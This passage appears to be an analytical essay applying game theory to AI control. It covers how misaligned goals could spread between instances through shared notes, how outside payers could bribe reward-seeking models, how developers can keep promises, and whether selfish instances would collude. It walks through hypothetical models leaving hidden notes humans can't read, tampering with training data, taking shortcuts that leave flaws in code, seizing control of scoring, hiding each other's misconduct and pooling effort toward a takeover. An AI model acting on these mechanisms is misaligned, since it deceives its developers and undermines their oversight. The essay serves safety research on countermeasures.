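A notes file, an outsider who wants to influence a model, and the developer who trains and runs it all outlast each run, so they can connect one subagent's work with the next one's, as an orchestrator can. A notes file carries information, an outsider can offer a payoff, and a developer can do both. Notes may sometimes carry goals too, and a subagent that picks up a long-term goal is no longer a short-run player.

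### What a notes file can enforce

Suppose the subagents in the inspection game share a notes file, and one of them writes that the orchestrator accepted job 14 without inspecting it. The note matters only if later subagents read it, expect fewer inspections and find that a shortcut now gives them a higher payoff. Their shortcuts could lower the orchestrator's payoff for many jobs, so an orchestrator that values later jobs has a reason to keep inspecting. The subagents punish the orchestrator by each doing what is best for themselves at the time, as the shop's customers do when they go back to the standard product.

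The file doesn't discipline the subagents in the same way, because a subagent that writes a false note, or no note, finishes its episode before anyone can react. If writing an accurate note takes 1 point of effort, a short-run player won't write it unless something in its own episode rewards it. Short-run players can use notes to discipline a long-run player, but the notes give them no reason to keep good records. Notes also won't discipline the orchestrator if it can edit the file or if later subagents never open it.

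Some notes take no effort to write. A short-run player is indifferent about writing them, so the best-response constraint doesn't determine whether it will, and a slight inclination can decide. Training doesn't remove such effortless habits, so among thousands of instances, a few may leave messages that serve some purpose beyond their own episode.

### How a long-term goal could spread

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that short-sighted motives may not last through a long deployment. It uses "fitness-seekers" to mean models that aim to do well in training and evaluation, such as on-episode reward seekers and models that aim to stay in deployment.

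The argument begins with an instance that picks up an ambitious goal while working, which might happen by chance or because its task was very ambitious. An instance that has hidden one flaw may also have to hide more and more to protect the first lie. A reward seeker may start to question what it wants. If it learns that its developer doesn't train deployed models, it has no reward left to seek, and its training doesn't settle what it should pursue instead.

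An instance with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit later instances, for example through memory files, chat channels or shared code, while an instance that wants only a high score today has no reason to recruit anyone. Messages meant to change their readers' goals will therefore come mostly from instances with long-term goals, even if such instances are rare.

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives an example of how values could spread "memetically", meaning from one instance to another rather than through training. An instance dislikes how its company treats AI models. Usually it just replaces some meaningless filler text with something more pleasant, but occasionally it leaves a note about the issue in a memory store that humans can't read. Later instances take up the cause, and eventually they care enough to tamper with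 the training data for future models. Tests before release could miss this because the model rarely or never behaved this way at the time, and testers can't easily recreate a memory store that built up over months.

A made-up example shows why the rarity of such instances may not help much. Suppose each instance that adopts the goal leaves one note, 20 later instances read it, and each reader has a 4% chance of adopting the goal. Each adopter then produces an average of 0.8 new ones, and the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 adopters in total. If the chance is 6%, each adopter produces an average of 1.2, and the number can keep growing. Each first note has only about a one-in-three chance of starting a chain that keeps growing, because a short chain can easily end by luck, but one such chain is enough. A developer who cleared the memory often enough to halve the number of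 readers would reduce the average from 1.2 to 0.6, and every chain would die out, but useful notes would be lost too.

Instances that share a long-term goal can act as one long-run player. The orchestrator's inspections would then deter them less, as is also true of models that seek reward beyond the current episode.

A commenter on the 2025 essay doubted that long-term goals would prevail. Text memories don't change the weights, so the commenter expected them to affect a model less than reinforcement learning does. If training hasn't produced a desire for power, the commenter argued, notes probably won't either. Short-term habits can also spread faster, because a memory that helps with today's task can spread every day, while one that is useful only on six-month projects goes through few rounds of selection. The commenter therefore expected sloppy work and cheating to spread first. The author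 replied that work done in deployment lasts, unlike most work done in training, so an instance whose project will continue next week has an obvious reason to care how later instances behave.

The evidence so far fits the reader's view better. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread readily through a shared record but only weakly through a predecessor's written notes. The cheating also served each agent's current task. As an example of a trait that spread during deployment, Redwood Research cites the chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That was a persona, not a plan that instances worked towards. Similarly, in the Mythos 5 incident, tools passed between runs, but there was no sign that goals did.

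According to *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed this risk explicitly, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and Meta's report on Muse Spark did not. Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that Mythos could not carry out long-term plans without people noticing fairly quickly. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected that limit to disappear soon.

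### What an outside payer could promise

A model that seeks only a high score is easy to satisfy, both for its developer and for others. An outsider with a long horizon, such as a rival company or another AI system, could offer it reward in return for help.

Suppose an outsider promises a subagent in the inspection game 20 extra points for taking a shortcut that leaves a flaw in the code, whether or not the orchestrator catches it. If the orchestrator inspects 40% of jobs, a shortcut gives the subagent an average of 6 points without the promise, compared with 7 for careful work. The promise makes the shortcut more attractive than careful work if the subagent thinks the chance of getting the extra points is above 1/20. Even if the orchestrator inspects every job, a chance above 7/20 is enough.

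Another instance that has picked up an ambitious goal could make the offer, perhaps through a hidden message in shared memory. Redwood Research also considers payers who never contact the model. Whoever holds power in the future could reward past actions that helped them gain it, and a model might expect this because it would take few resources. They might also simulate the model's situation many times and reward helpful behaviour in the simulations. A model that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would then have a reason to help. Redwood Research calls this kind of influence plausible but quite uncertain.

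Whether a payment years later would count as reward on the episode depends on what the model has learned to want. A model can be short-sighted about which actions it wants reward for, when the reward arrives, or both. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, with no limit on when the reward arrives. A model could care only about the score for its own run and still accept receiving it in ten years. But many fitness-seekers may ignore rewards that arrive much later, because in training their results depended only on what happened soon after they acted.

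| What the model wants | Would a payment years later count? |
|---|---|
| A high score before its run ends | No |
| A high score for its run, whenever it arrives | Yes, if the payer can still identify the run |
| Training updates that reinforce its actions | Only if the payer has the weights and trains them |
| To be the model in use | Only if the payer would use it |

Some training methods could make a model take late payments more seriously. A developer might give a provisional reward at once and revise it months later, when a project's results are known. This would help the model learn to plan, but would also teach it that later changes to its score matter.

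The promise also has to be credible. By the time the reward is due, the model has already helped, and the payer has nothing more to gain by giving it. A payer who will need help from other models has a reason to build a reputation for keeping promises, but a power that doesn't exist yet has no track record. But entering a high score takes so little effort that even a weak inclination to keep promises could be enough. Redwood Research thinks a promise from other AIs would probably be credible as long as they seemed able to take control.

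The developer can make a competing offer. Suppose the model sees a 95% chance that the developer stays in control and gives it 10 points for refusing, and a 5% chance that the outsider wins and rewards its help. The outsider must then promise more than 0.95 × 10/0.05 = 190 points, so a promise of 200 is enough if the model always wants more points. A model with limited wants is much harder to bribe. If it wants only full marks, and 10 is full marks, no promise is large enough.

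Training may discourage models from acting on imagined payments. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, points out that a forecaster that shapes its answers to please future AIs will lose reward in training, which may remove the habit, though it could survive if training leaves enough room for it. Redwood Research suggests training copies of a model in situations that look identical, with different people designing each copy's reward, and deploying only the copy trained on the developer's reward.

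Nobody has yet shown that models respond to distant payers. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current reward-seeking models mostly try to please the grader with no further purpose, though the contrastive-belief test can't confirm this. A variant of the test could help. One copy of a model would learn from invented documents that a future payer rewards help with some project, and another copy would learn that the payer never does.

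### When developers keep their word

Developers deal with one model instance after another, and they control the reward that many fitness-seekers pursue. A developer's promise can therefore change a short-run player's best response, if the model believes the promise.

Developers can use such trust to change a model's target without retraining it. If the model believes the description of scoring in its prompt, the developer can describe a new way of scoring. Redwood Research recommends that developers keep these descriptions honest, at least in a trusted part of the prompt. It doubts that a developer could get away for long with describing rewards honestly during training and lying after release. A stateless model with frozen weights would have no way to find out, but models that learn from past dealings, even just through shared context, would probably discover the lies.

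The shop's payoffs show how much discovery matters. Suppose honesty earns the developer 2 per task, lying to a trusting model earns 3, and dealing with a distrustful model earns 1. Each lie has a probability *d* of coming to light, after which no model trusts the developer again. Honesty is the better plan if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

If every lie is discovered, δ must be at least 1/2, as for the shop, but if only one in ten is, δ must be at least about 0.91. If no lies are discovered, even a very patient developer has no reputational reason to be honest. The memory that might let goals spread between instances could therefore also keep developers honest.

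Developers control much of what their models read, so someone else should keep the record, as with an orchestrator's inspections. If an outside organisation logged each promise and payment, even a belief that there is a small chance the developer always keeps its word could make trust possible.

Arun describes how a trusted developer could get long-term forecasts from short-sighted models. Suppose the developer asks in August who will win an election in November. A model that cares only about a score it will get soon has a reason to write something that looks impressive in August. The developer can instead ask for a chain of predictions:

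1. In August, the model predicts what it will say in September about its October forecast.
2. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and the developer scores the August answer against this.
3. In October, it forecasts the election, and the developer scores the September answer against this.
4. In November, the developer scores the October forecast against the result.

The October forecaster is scored against the November result, so it does best by giving its honest estimate. The September forecaster does best by predicting that estimate, and the August forecaster by predicting September's answer. Reasoning back from a known last round destroys cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it gives every forecaster a reason to be honest. Without the November result, the forecasters could agree on any answer.

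The method fails if the developer loses control of the scoring before November, or if the model doubts that the scores will arrive. A forecast that affects the election could also be self-fulfilling. Biases can also add up from one forecaster to the next. If each forecaster leans 2 percentage points towards one candidate and expects the next to do the same, the August answer could be 6 points too high. Training on the scores would reduce this error, because each mismatch between neighbouring forecasts lowers the reward.

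Developers could also make deals with models about their general conduct. Redwood Research proposes giving fitness-seekers most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and ordinary work earns an average of 0.4. Seizing control of the scoring would earn 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed, so a model that cares only about its score would try it if the chance of success were above 40%. Suppose the developer then guarantees 0.95 unless it catches the model undermining its control, and adds up to 0.05 for good work. Even without the bonus, a model that is 99% sure of getting the 0.95 would try to seize control only if the chance of success were above about 94%.

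The guarantee might also improve work that is hard to check, because the model would gain little by making its work look better than it is. But the model might put in less effort if it had been working for the reward. A greater danger is that other aims take over. If a model aims mostly for a high score but also slightly for power, it might act mainly to gain power once its score is guaranteed.

Developers also have to find out what a model wants. In an informal trial reported in March 2026, a researcher offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it most wanted. The model mostly denied having such preferences. The denial may have been true, or the model may have expected disapproval. If a developer withdraws every model that admits to unwanted motives, it will select over time for models that don't admit to them.

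### Whether selfish instances would pool their efforts

Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are less likely to collude than models that share one long-term goal. An on-episode reward seeker would report another instance if that raised its own reward, and a short episode gives it little chance to take control of anything. It may not even be able to rely on copies it launches. A copy running out of the developer's sight would probably expect no training, so it's unclear what it would gain by helping. Models that want to stay deployed are a partial exception, because they may hide each other's misconduct if exposure could lead the developer to withdraw them all.

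Yet the same essay predicts that sufficiently capable instances could find a way to work together, and Redwood Research elsewhere calls the arguments that collusion would be difficult very fragile. The instances would have to overcome the incentive to let others do the work, as another invented example shows. Suppose many instances could help with a takeover that, if it succeeds, earns them 10 points each. Helping raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point but loses the helper 1 point. If everyone gets the 10 points whether or not they helped, helping adds only 0.1 points to an instance's expected reward, less than the point it loses, so nobody helps.

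That changes if a payer can tell which instances helped and rewards only those. Helping is then worth 10*P* − 1, where *P* is the chance of success, so an instance gains by helping if *P* is above 10%. Each instance will therefore help if it expects the others to help, and refuse if it expects them to refuse.

A reward for informers makes this harder. If the developer gives 5 points for a report, helping is better only if *P* is above 60%. If one report is enough to stop the plan and each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That is below 60%, so each participant does better by reporting.

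These obstacles apply to instances with short episodes, no trustworthy payer and little chance of success. Greater capability could raise *P*, make a payer's promise more believable and help instances predict what the others will do. Selfishness therefore gives more reason for confidence in today's models than in much more capable ones.

Developers also affect how much the instances' interests overlap. Redwood Research notes that a model told to advance AI capabilities in general has more to gain from taking control than subagents that are each rewarded for one small research task. It adds that separate rewards make the subagents collaborate less well. If a developer instead kept training a deployed model on how much each action added to the success of the whole deployment, the model might treat the entire deployment as a single episode, and instances that used to compete for reward would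 share an interest in raising the same reward.
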